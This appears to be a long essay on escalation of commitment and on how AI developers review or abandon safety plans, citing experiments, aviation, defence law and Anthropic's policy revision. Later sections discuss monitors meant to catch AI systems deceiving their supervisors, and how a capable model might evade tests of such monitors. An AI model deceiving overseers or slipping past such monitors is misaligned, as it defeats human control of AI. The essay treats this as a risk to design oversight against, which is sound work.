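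Some participants then went straight to the test. Others first repeated a goal to themselves, "I will only work with the best strategy!" Two more groups repeated the goal and added an if-then rule for disappointing feedback. One group's rule was to switch strategies, and the other's was to think about how things had been going with the current strategy.

The test paused after ten screens and then continued for another ten. On the second ten, some participants scored points nine times and the rest only once. Everyone then received a report on the first ten screens, which put them at the 65th percentile, between "poor" and "moderate" on the scale provided. They could change strategy or carry on. The scores were invented and the strategies made no difference to them, but the participants didn't know that. These are the shares who changed strategy:

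| Instruction | Recent results declining | Recent results improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| "If it fails, switch" | 58% | 57% |
| "If it fails, think it over" | 70% | 35% |

People without a rule mostly stayed, and their recent results made little difference. People with the switching rule changed more often, but they were just as likely to change when they had scored on nine of the last ten screens and had good reason to stay. Only those who had planned to think it over gave much weight to how things were going, which is what a review should get people to do. The bad report described a period that was already over, which is also the usual fault of company reports.

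The goal by itself had almost no effect. This is a bad sign for safety plans that only advise their owners to stay flexible, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* does when it discusses giving up on rapid development.

The groups had only 22 to 24 people each, so the gap between 39% and 70% amounts to about seven people, and the difference between 70% and 58% could easily be chance. When Henderson and colleagues tested whether recent results changed the effect of the thinking rule, the evidence fell slightly short of the usual standard (p = 0.07), though a separate analysis of that group alone gave p = 0.02. In an earlier pilot study, people with a switching rule were no more dissatisfied with their strategy than people without one, but more of them changed it. Those without the rule apparently disliked their results and carried on anyway, so a review that only makes people aware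 of bad results may not be enough.

A second experiment added time pressure. Forty-eight people in New York imagined commuting to a new job by bus, train or car. In the scenario, they had arrived late on seven of the last ten days, and their boss had told them that their punctuality was somewhat poor. Half of them had 5.5 seconds to say how likely they were to keep travelling the same way. Henderson and colleagues converted the answers to a seven-point scale on which higher numbers mean a greater likelihood of changing. Among people with the switching rule, the average rose from 4.50 without time pressure to 6.67 with it. Among people who had planned to think, the average did not clearly change (4.58 without time pressure and 4.08 with it).

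Every participant in this experiment had one of the two rules, so it can't show whether hurried thinking is better than none. Companies also have much longer than 5.5 seconds to decide. Still, if a company schedules its safety review for the week before a launch, the reviewers will have the least time when the decision matters most. It would be better to hold the review early enough that a delay would cause little disruption.

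### Deliberating, and judging as an outsider

A plan to think harder may make people more cautious about everything. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) had 83 people do a version of Staw's investment exercise. Some had planned to deliberate thoroughly if the situation looked unfavourable. After bad news, these people gave their chosen division less than the other groups did, taken together (p = 0.03). But there was no sign that the plan's effect depended on whether the news was good or bad (p = 0.57), though the researchers advise caution about this result. Such a plan could therefore lead a reviewer to trim every budget, regardless of the evidence.

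Their next two experiments used a form of poker played for real money, in which players could see the computer's cards as well as their own. Each player started a round with 310 points and paid to reveal five shared cards one at a time, at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points. Players who quit lost what they had paid so far. A winning hand earned 620 points and a losing hand earned nothing. The researchers could calculate the chance of losing at every step, so they didn't have to invent any feedback.

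In the first poker experiment, with 63 people, those who had planned to deliberate in unfavourable situations matched their decisions to the odds more closely than those who had planned to decide quickly. They also took longer, especially when their cards were bad. In the second, with 102 people, one group planned to deliberate whenever a new card appeared, another planned to decide quickly, and a third had no plan. The deliberators again followed the odds more closely than the quick deciders, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the group with no plan fell between them. The deliberators took 3.37 seconds on average, compared with 3.15 for people with no plan.

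Whether to continue depends on the value of success as well as its probability. Ignoring draws, a player facing the last card should spend the 160 points if the chance of winning 620 is above about 26%, so someone with a 70% chance of losing should carry on. A reviewer who stopped every project that was more likely to fail than succeed would make the opposite mistake to escalation, stopping some projects too early. To avoid this, the reviewer would need to know what success was worth.

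Research on professional project reviewers offers some support for deliberation. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* examined the early stages of product development and found that reviewers who think rationally escalate less than those who follow their intuition. The result held in a randomised experiment that induced experienced practitioners to think either rationally or intuitively before deciding.

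However, companies usually review plans in groups, and a group can talk itself into continuing. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer asked groups of three students to act as a city council committee building a kindergarten. The news about the project got worse over three rounds, and by the last round the kindergarten had opened but there was oil in the sandbox. In each round, the students discussed the project and agreed on how much of the budget to spend on it.

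In the first experiment, all 39 groups intended to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Some adopted this only as a goal, while others made it an if-then rule that began "If we are about to make an investment decision". Only the groups with this rule cut their spending after bad news. A second experiment, with 46 groups, compared the if-then rule with no instructions and with a general goal of investing well. Groups without the rule increased their spending as the news got worse, while groups with it held theirs steady. In the last round, the if-then groups spent less than those without instructions (p = 0.039), but the evidence that they spent less than the groups with a general goal was weaker (p = 0.081).

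Groups without the rule also saw the problems. In the second experiment, all three kinds of group rated the kindergarten a less reasonable project by the end, but two of them still gave it more money.

No group in either experiment spent less than half its budget on the kindergarten, which was the minimum for continuing as planned. The rule curbed overspending but didn't lead any group to abandon the project. Wieber and colleagues think continuing was sensible because nothing suggested the kindergarten was doomed. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether an outsider's view helps people stop altogether, which a failing safety plan might require.

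### Reviews in banks and product development

The students received their bad news from an experimenter, but in a bank the person who has to report that a loan is going wrong may be the person who made it. In the study by McNamara and colleagues, some lenders resisted downgrading a loan's risk rating. A downgrade was evidence of trouble and also brought scrutiny, so a lender who left the rating alone could keep the file away from the people most likely to challenge it.

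Banks also seem more likely to acknowledge bad loans when their senior executives leave. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted how much the banks set aside for loan losses. Newcomers may see the old loans more clearly. They also have a selfish reason to declare losses early, while people will still blame their predecessors, and a bank with many bad loans may be more likely to replace its executives. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise to rely on the executives who approved a loan to be the first to write it off.

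Product developers have gone furthest in building reviews into their work. In a stage-gate process, a project is divided into stages, and at a "gate" after each one, managers decide whether to fund the next. The company commits only a little money at a time and can stop cheaply. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied this process at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and found that commitment to projects could escalate despite the gates, or partly because of them.

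Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly show a business case to be wrong. By the time better information was available, people were concentrating on finishing the project and were less inclined to update the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the project attracted more attention from the organisation, which appeared to make the company less likely to end it. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

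The last of these is the most troubling for safety plans. Bad news can make cancellation less likely, because senior managers who have taken up a problem may want to solve it. Sometimes they will succeed, so not every rescued project was a mistake. A developer that found its monitoring method failing might likewise assign its best engineers to fix it. That effort could be worthwhile, but the company could still be training larger models that depend on a method it had just found unreliable.

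Later reviews can make the current one less decisive. If a board meets every quarter, anyone who is unsure can say that the next meeting will have better evidence. Waiting makes sense only if the board will stop the project at that meeting when the evidence is bad, but by then it will have another meeting to wait for. The usual advice is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, challenge that advice for "real options" settings, in which managers invest now and keep the option of getting out later. A new decision maker has no earlier decision to defend, but she can still put off stopping because there will be another review.

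Gates can also stop projects that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast* investigates whether this happens at companies that use them, in a setting where people usually underestimate the workload at the start. Safety research probably has this problem too. If a team's first estimates were too optimistic, its plan will look worse at every review even if the approach is sound. A reviewer who took every delay as a sign of failure would drop good plans along with bad ones.

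### How a review goes wrong

These studies suggest that how organisations run reviews is a bigger problem than how rarely they hold them. The plan's owner usually supplies the evidence, which is hard to avoid because the owner knows the most. But the owner also chooses which tests to run and which results to put on the first page. A second account from a rival team inside the company would help, as would rotating the people who write the reports, because someone who knows that a successor will soon go through the same files has less reason to leave things out.

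Plan owners can seriously mislead a review board without lying, by withholding bad reports. Suppose a board reviews 100 plans, of which 20 are failing. If the teams are candid, they report trouble in 16 of the 20 failing plans and, by mistake, in 8 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves 76 clean reports, four of them on failing plans, so a plan with a clean report has about a 5% chance of failing. Now suppose the teams withhold half of their bad reports. There are then 88 clean reports, 12 of them on failing plans, and the chance rises to nearly 14%. The review is still useful, because a plan with a clean report is less likely to be failing than the 20% base rate. But a board that assumes the teams are candid will put the risk at about 5%, less than half the true figure.

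Teams hold back bad reports mainly because making them has unpleasant consequences. An AI researcher who reports that a safety method has failed may face a delayed launch and annoyed colleagues. If the company announces that it will respond to bad findings with more oversight, it gives researchers another reason not to report them. It could instead apply the same scrutiny to every team on a fixed schedule, so that no team could avoid it by hiding a problem. This would use up reviewers' time on projects that are going well, but they would also see the failing ones, even if nobody had flagged them.

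In most reviews, the project also continues by default, even if the meeting runs out of time or the board can't agree. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule instead stops the project when the board is divided. A milder rule would let the plan's approval expire on the review date unless someone signs a new approval and gives reasons. That person could still renew a bad plan, but the plan would not continue just because nobody discussed it.

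### Review duties in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess their safety framework every 12 months after they first place such a model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. Each assessment must cover both whether the framework still suits the risks and whether the company has followed it.

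The code also requires reports on individual models. A company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to review their published framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

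Both sets of rules call for reviews on a fixed schedule, and for earlier action when certain events occur. SB 53 leaves it to each developer to specify in its framework what should trigger an update. Combining the two is sensible, because a serious discovery shouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled review. But the company decides whether it has reasonable grounds for an early assessment, much as the lenders decided whether to downgrade their borrowers, so the fixed date matters most for companies that are reluctant to look for problems.

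The company also does the reviewing and collects most of the evidence. Neither law makes a framework lapse if its annual review is inconclusive. SB 53 does forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach officers and directors at least quarterly. The channel lets a board hear about a failing safety method from someone other than the person in charge of it, and may be more useful than the annual review.

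These duties cover safety frameworks, which are only part of a plan for superintelligence. A company could review its framework every year, find it adequate and never ask whether AI systems will be able to do the alignment research that its longer-term plan depends on.

### Yearly reviews and four-month doublings

AI systems improve a lot in a year. One common measure of their progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, maintains the best-known series of these measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026) both put the doubling time at about four months.

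At that rate the horizon doubles three times between yearly reviews, growing eightfold. Suppose a company's plan relies on a person checking an AI's research at the end of each task, and at the time of the review those tasks take a skilled person a day. By the next review, the same rule would allow the AI to do eight working days' worth of research before anyone checked it. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold between six-monthly reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones.

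The four-month figure might not last. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the horizon would roughly triple in a year. METR has since warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so reviewers may not know how much longer a new model's horizon is. Many of a plan's assumptions are also unrelated to task length, such as a government's willingness to enforce an agreement, which can collapse in a week or hold for a decade.

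A yearly review is too slow on its own for assumptions about what AI can do. It would make more sense to review them before each major training run and each large increase in what a model is allowed to do unsupervised, with the yearly review as a backstop. Reviews would then become more frequent if progress sped up.

Frequent reviews can miss a gradual decline because each one may find very little change. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 95% of the deceptive actions that testers plant, and the figure drops by three percentage points every quarter. No single drop looks alarming, and a team can blame each one on a harder test, but after two years the monitoring catches only 71%. Flight crews have similar trouble with weather that worsens a little at a time. Reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing each result with what the plan assumed at the start, instead of with the previous review,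 but only if somebody wrote the original figure down.

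## Abandonment conditions stated in advance

Besides recording the figure they started from, a plan's owners can state how far it may fall before they abandon the part of the plan that depends on it. Such an abandonment condition settles most of the decision before anyone has a failing project to defend, whereas a review clause leaves it to whoever attends the meeting.

An abandonment condition has four parts. The first two are a measure, such as the share of planted deceptive actions that a monitoring system catches, and a threshold, say 90%. The third is someone to judge whether the result is below the threshold. The fourth is a default, which is what happens after a bad result if nobody makes a further decision.

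A promise to stop "if monitoring proves inadequate" has no measure and no threshold, so managers who want to continue can say that the monitoring is adequate. A company can also state an exact threshold but forget to specify what happens if the board can't agree on how to respond to a bad result. Training will then continue by default.

Airlines have a rule with the same parts. A crew must break off an approach if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height. The instruments supply the measurements, the airline sets the limits, and the pilots judge whether the aircraft is within them. The manual makes going around the default, but in practice the default is to land, because an aircraft on approach keeps descending unless the crew intervenes.

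### Rules for stopping a failed product

Early evidence for setting a threshold in advance was encouraging. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to evidence that a project was losing money. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. The others were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. FORRT's atlas lists one failed replication, under *Deescalation strategies*, but it concerned how people were held accountable. The atlas lists no attempt to replicate the result for minimum targets.

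In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five aids for senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failed product. Better information did little to reduce persistence, and neither did asking the executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Committing them to a rule that had already been set worked much better, and bringing in a new decision maker worked slightly better still, but none of the aids brought persistence down to the level of the control group.

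*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes a later version of the exercise. A company considers spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. Two years after the launch, the market is growing faster than expected, but an unfixable production problem has kept the valve's market share well below the forecast. The company would do better to sell the machinery.

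In the 1997 study, all 20 academic experts who were given the financial figures chose to stop. Between 45% and 100% of the managers continued, depending on the condition. That range presumably excludes the control group, in which 14 of 41 people (34%) continued. If so, at least 45% of the managers continued even with the most successful aid.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so it is hard to say why Simonson and Staw's targets worked when the executives' own rules did not. The study of executives is probably the better guide to AI safety plans, because the developer that would have to stop usually sets its own thresholds.

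People can also reinterpret a rule more easily if they wrote it themselves. Suppose an executive writes that she will withdraw the valve if its market share is below 30%, because she thinks a share that low would mean customers disliked it. The share turns out to be 22%, but the cause is a production problem. She can sincerely say that she never meant the rule for this case. If somebody else had written it, she would have to persuade them that it did not apply.

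She may also misread the evidence. Biyalogorsky and colleagues ran their version with 142 MBA students and middle managers. After they excluded people who had not wanted to launch the valve, or presumably would not have, 68 of the remaining 130 continued with it. Those who had made the launch decision themselves were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for what people believed about the valve by then (p = 0.12). The main problem was that people let their early optimism influence how they read the bad news.

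People may also change their minds about which evidence matters. The participants learned that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's chances of success and market growth for only 8%. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest that people give a factor less weight once the news about it is bad. A manager could accept that market share was terrible but decide that growth had mattered more all along. A condition that requires judging the evidence as a whole leaves room for this. Relying on one number would prevent it, but that number may turn out to be a poor measure.

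### Just below the threshold

A rule can even encourage people to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave a version of the valve case to 128 MBA students. Some learned that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%, and the others had no such rule. In both groups the share had fallen to 23.75% after two years, so the students with the rule should have stopped, but 72.6% of them continued, compared with 50.8% of those without a rule.

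The difference was larger among students who had inherited the valve. Of these, 68.8% of those with the rule continued, compared with 35.5% of those without it. A rule set by the company and a new decision maker were the two remedies that had worked best on the executives, but combining them did not work on the students.

Liang repeated the experiment with another 129 students and a much worse product. This time the rule required a share of at least 10% and stated that the company should otherwise terminate the project. The share was 9.5%. Overall, 60% of students with the rule continued and 42.9% without it did, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had inherited the valve, the figures were 56% and 25%, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

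Liang attributes this to the students treating the threshold as a target. A 23.75% share looks like a near miss when compared with a 25% minimum, though it is disappointing given the company's original hopes. Students with the rule did rate the results as less bad and the objective as easier to reach.

In both experiments the share was only 5% below the minimum, so the results may not apply to a product that misses by a wide margin. But a measure of AI safety may well decline gradually, and then the first result below the threshold will be only slightly below it. A team whose monitor catches 89 of 100 deceptive actions when the minimum is 90 will be tempted to fix the monitor and carry on. The students could also ignore the rule, because falling below the minimum had no effect unless they decided to withdraw the valve.

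### Automatic sales and reminders

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, which economists call the disposition effect. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, tested whether a rule that executes automatically would reduce it. In their experiment, 72 participants recruited at the University of Konstanz traded six assets for real money over about 30 rounds. In each round an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, which the participants did not know. An asset that had lost a lot therefore probably had a low chance of rising, so it made sense to sell it.

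One group decided on every sale themselves. Another chose a lower and an upper price limit for each asset they bought, and the computer sold their whole holding if the price reached either. The remaining group also chose limits, but the computer only told them when the price had reached one, and they still had to decide whether to sell. These are the average shares of possible sales that each group made:

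| Group | Assets at a loss | Assets at a gain |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| Limits with automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Limits with a reminder | 5.0% | 13.8% |

People with automatic sales sold losing assets about four times as readily as the others, and they were no quicker to sell winning ones. The reminder made no detectable difference. In the maze experiment, telling people that their plan was failing had been enough, but those people had not known it until then. These traders could already see the price, so they learned little from the reminder except that they had once intended to sell.

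Traders could also easily avoid or undo an automatic sale. They could set limits so extreme that the price would never reach them, and about a third of those with automatic sales used no real limits. They could change a limit in any round, or buy the asset back immediately at the price they had just received. Yet Fischbacher and colleagues report that people did not buy back what the computer had sold at a loss. The sale seems to have worked because it happened by default. The researchers think that people intend to accept losses but balk when the time comes, and that some know this about themselves and welcome the help.

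The experiment was small, and the evidence that automatic sales made people realise more losses only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.049). A price is also a much better trigger than most measures of AI safety, since nobody can dispute it. Still, a developer can make some things automatic. For example, it could let an AI system work unsupervised for three months at a time, with that permission expiring unless the system has passed its latest test.

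### Airlines and the Pentagon

Crews almost never follow the decades-old rule to break off an unstable approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews break off only about 3% of those. The analysis of 16,000 recorded approaches found fewer unstable landings, perhaps because it counted only aircraft that had arrived too high or too fast.

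Pilots do not write this rule, so it can't be failing because authors reinterpret their own words. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used two worldwide surveys, one of pilots and one of airline managers, to look for the reasons crews break it. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and underestimated the risk of landing from an unstable approach. Crews also communicated poorly about whether to go around. Managers rarely did anything about crews who broke the rule, and they also underestimated the risk. Some of these crews were probably showing plan continuation bias, but others were ignoring a rule that was rarely enforced.

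The pilots had a point about the criteria. Blajev and Curtis concluded that parts of the Foundation's own guidance might encourage crews to break off approaches that carried very little risk. Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If a threshold is too strict, people learn they can cross it safely, and they may ignore it when the danger is real.

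Following the rule would save lives, though probably not as many as the Foundation's headline figure implies. Blajev and Curtis say that a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of cases of aircraft running off the runway over 16 years, and therefore 54% of all accidents. The 54% appears to be 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, which treats all of those accidents as if the aircraft had run off the runway. Just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a stable approach, so the rule for unstable approaches would not have applied to them until the last moments.

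Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic criteria, a compliance target for each airline, and a follow-up, without punishment, whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. They think automated alerts could be the most effective measure. An alert would help a crew that had not noticed its approach was unstable, but would do less for one that, like the traders who ignored their reminders, knew and wanted to continue anyway.

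US law sets a stronger default for weapons programmes. The Nunn-McCurdy provisions require the Pentagon to terminate a major programme if its unit cost rises at least 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. The programme can continue only if the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs.

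Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the ageing Minuteman III, crossed the threshold in January 2024. In July the Pentagon put its cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, but certified the programme anyway. It also withdrew approval for engineering development and ordered a restructuring. The law therefore had some effect, because it made officials defend the programme in public and reorganise it.

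Keeping Sentinel may have been the right decision. But the largest and most important programmes can most easily pass a test of whether they are essential, however badly they are going. A company building superintelligence would also argue that its work was too important to stop and that worse people would do it otherwise. An abandonment condition with an exception for important projects would therefore probably have no effect.

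### Quitting too soon

Abandonment conditions can also end good projects. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argues that people set a mental budget for a type of expense, track their spending against it, and wrongly stop investing when it runs out. Heath's evidence included a laboratory study with real money. Suppose a team has spent its whole $10 million budget on a monitoring tool, and another $1 million would complete a tool worth $5 million. The team should spend the extra $1 million. If it stops because the budget is gone, it is basing the decision on past spending, just as an escalating manager does.

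People also give up early when searching for something. In another experiment, participants paid a small amount for each draw from an urn that had an 85% chance of containing winning balls. The best strategy was to quit after ten unsuccessful draws, but three-quarters had quit by the sixth. A research team looking for a workable alignment method may be in a similar position, with a good chance that one exists and a series of failures so far.

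Fréry (2022), in *A way for decision-makers to ensure things don't escalate*, repeats the common business advice to publicly announce the largest acceptable loss before a project begins. Making the limit public helps protect a manager's reputation. The trust experiments found that managers who persist look trustworthy, but a manager who has promised to stop at a certain loss can keep her word by stopping. However, a loss limit builds the mistake Heath identified into the plan, because it measures what the project has already cost, which doesn't show whether the next dollar is worth spending. She could protect her reputation equally well by instead announcing a minimum result the project must reach to continue.

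Researchers have paid less attention to quitting too soon. DFG's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a project summary from Germany's main research funding agency, describes an objection by the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt. He argues that stopping was always the right answer in earlier studies of remedies for escalation, so researchers counted a remedy as successful whenever people invested less. A remedy that only made people timid would have looked just as good. If managers used such a remedy on a sound project after a few setbacks, they might abandon the project.

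The objection applies to the valve experiments, since selling the machinery was always the right choice. We can't tell from the results whether the executives would have obeyed a predetermined rule just as readily if it had told them to withdraw a good product. The objection applies less to the stop-loss experiment, because people with automatic sales did not also start selling their winning assets. The poker experiments avoided the problem by judging players against the actual odds, but people with a simple rule to switch after bad feedback made the mistake Schulz-Hardt describes.

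Before a clinical trial starts, researchers may set a "futility" boundary, a result so poor that the treatment is very unlikely to prove useful, and stop the trial if the data cross it. They can calculate beforehand how often the boundary would stop a trial of a treatment that works. Safety planners can do a similar calculation for any abandonment condition based on a test.

### A weak condition and a stronger one

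Suppose a developer plans to hand much of its alignment research to AI systems and relies on an automated monitor to catch any that deceive their human supervisors. A weak abandonment condition might read:

> If monitoring proves inadequate, the company will reconsider its use of AI systems in safety research.

A stronger version would be:

> Every three months, and before any larger training run, an outside tester hides 100 new deceptive actions in the AI systems' work. If the monitor catches fewer than 90, a person must check each step of the systems' work from that day, and the company starts no larger training run. The tester reports the result directly to the board. Both restrictions remain until the monitor catches at least 180 of 200 new actions in a single retest by the same tester. If it fails the retest, the company drops this monitoring method. Changes to these numbers apply only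 after the next scheduled test.

Simonson and Staw's result for minimum targets supports replacing "inadequate" with a number. A single number also stops managers from deciding, after a bad result, that something else mattered more. The 90 is an illustration, and a real developer would have to work out how much undetected deception it could survive.

The board or a regulator should choose the number, because the executives' own rules had so little effect. But they should consult the monitoring team while drafting the condition, since the airlines' experience suggests that people ignore a limit they think is unrealistic.

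Several findings support using an outside tester. Some bank lenders resisted downgrading their own loans, and a new decision maker was the most effective aid for the executives. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested separating first decisions from later ones in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Liang's newcomers are a reason not to rely on this separation alone, so the tester only counts what the monitor catches and has no vote on whether to continue.

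The stop-loss experiment is the best evidence for making the loss of permission automatic. An automatic rule also deals with Liang's near misses, because a result of 89 has the same effect as a result of 40, and nobody decides whether it was close enough. The ban on larger training runs is meant to stop the company from abandoning its monitoring plan while continuing the development programme.

A larger test distinguishes good monitors from bad ones more reliably. Suppose a monitor must catch at least 90% of the planted actions to pass. With 100 planted actions, a monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would fail about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would fail about 90% of the time. With only 20, the first would fail about 8% of the time and the second about 60%. The smaller test would therefore cause more unnecessary stops and miss about four in ten of the bad monitors.

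The rules for retesting matter for the same reason. The bad monitor has about a 10% chance of passing a test of 100 actions. If the team could keep repeating the test, the bad monitor would have a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts. Its chance of passing a single retest of 200 actions is only about 3%. The sound monitor would almost certainly pass that retest, so an unlucky first result would delay the company but not make it abandon the method. The retest is the main protection against the error that worried Schulz-Hardt.

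These figures hold only if the planted actions resemble real deception and the monitor's chance of catching each one is independent of the others. A capable model might deceive people in ways the tester had not imagined, and a score of 95 would be weak evidence that the monitor could catch such deception. The condition also covers only one assumption, and a plan for superintelligence may rest on dozens.

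Conditions therefore can't replace reviews. *De-escalation Mechanisms in High-technology Product Innovation* draws on interviews with 31 managers and engineers about 15 projects that their companies had ended early. The interviewees described methods such as constantly checking the project's assumptions, holding internal competitions and dropping individual features. According to Liang, none of the teams reported using a stopping rule. The study covers only stopped projects, so it can't show how often these methods fail. But it does show that people can abandon a project, or just the part that isn't working, without having written down beforehand exactly when they would.

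The company could also delete the whole condition, as a developer can with any pause commitment it has written for itself. The clause that delays changes would hold the company to the condition only through the next scheduled test. If a regulator or a contract with another party kept the condition in place, the company would need somebody else's agreement to remove it.

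## What AI developers did when their own conditions were met

Anthropic dropped a condition of this kind in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. The condition was probably the best-known promise to stop in the AI industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, summarises it as a promise to pause developing and deploying models if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability.

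OpenAI kept its own written condition in place and had to decide in August 2026 whether a model had met it. The two companies provide most of the available evidence on whether developers keep safety plans too long or drop them too readily.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

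Level 3 came into force in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, but it introduced the stricter safeguards, at what it later called reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky had helped devise policies of this kind and later led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that without a rule very like this one, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

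Level 4 was much harder. People at Anthropic generally took it to mean protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it almost as much. Anthropic could have defined level 4 to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

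Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and it will grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review these reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic's models in February did not yet require review. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

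### Working under the old policy

Karnofsky's account contains the best evidence from an AI company that a written safety plan can narrow people's attention. The old policy emphasised preventing the theft of model weights, so Anthropic worked hard on measures such as limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks that was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

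He had been pushing for a new policy for about a year and wishes the change had come much faster. He thought people had begun to treat the old text as a "sacred cow", so that any loosening seemed dishonourable whatever its merits. The objection to detailed plans predicts something close to this. Anthropic's staff may have overlooked ordinary security work because the policy directed their attention elsewhere, much as the students who planned to use IMDb overlooked Wikipedia.

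Karnofsky has a stake in this account because he is defending a change he led. He also credits the policy with getting busy people in many departments to cooperate on preventing jailbreaks, which they might not otherwise have done, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy helped when it directed people's attention to the right problem, but otherwise it wasted their effort.

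The promise to pause also affected how people assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. But its assessors, much like the bank lenders who resisted downgrading their borrowers, would have faced unwelcome consequences for honestly reporting a bad result.

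He expects people to be more honest in the new risk reports because a bad finding brings no drastic penalty. He may be right, but a company can also publish an honest report and then carry on. Anthropic could instead have dealt with the pressure by keeping the penalty and letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its new external reviewers will comment publicly on its reasoning, which is useful, but they will not decide whether it must stop.

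### Learning or retreat

Anthropic says it made the change mainly because its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the higher requirements alone. It supports the last claim by citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

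Karnofsky adds that a pause by one company would probably achieve little. Some competitors are not far behind and would see it as an opportunity. The pause also wouldn't necessarily alarm governments, because a company that can't show its models are safe often can't show that they are dangerous either. He expects this to remain true for a long time, during which a company that paused would seem to be raising a false alarm.

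Critics see Anthropic as abandoning a promise just as it is about to become hard to keep. Karnofsky answers several versions of this criticism, including that Anthropic is encouraging a race to the bottom and that it should have kept the old rule until the last possible moment. Some people want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible because they expect them to do the wrong thing under pressure. He thinks this is partly fair, but that a rigid promise can also commit a company to something that turns out to be bad for safety.

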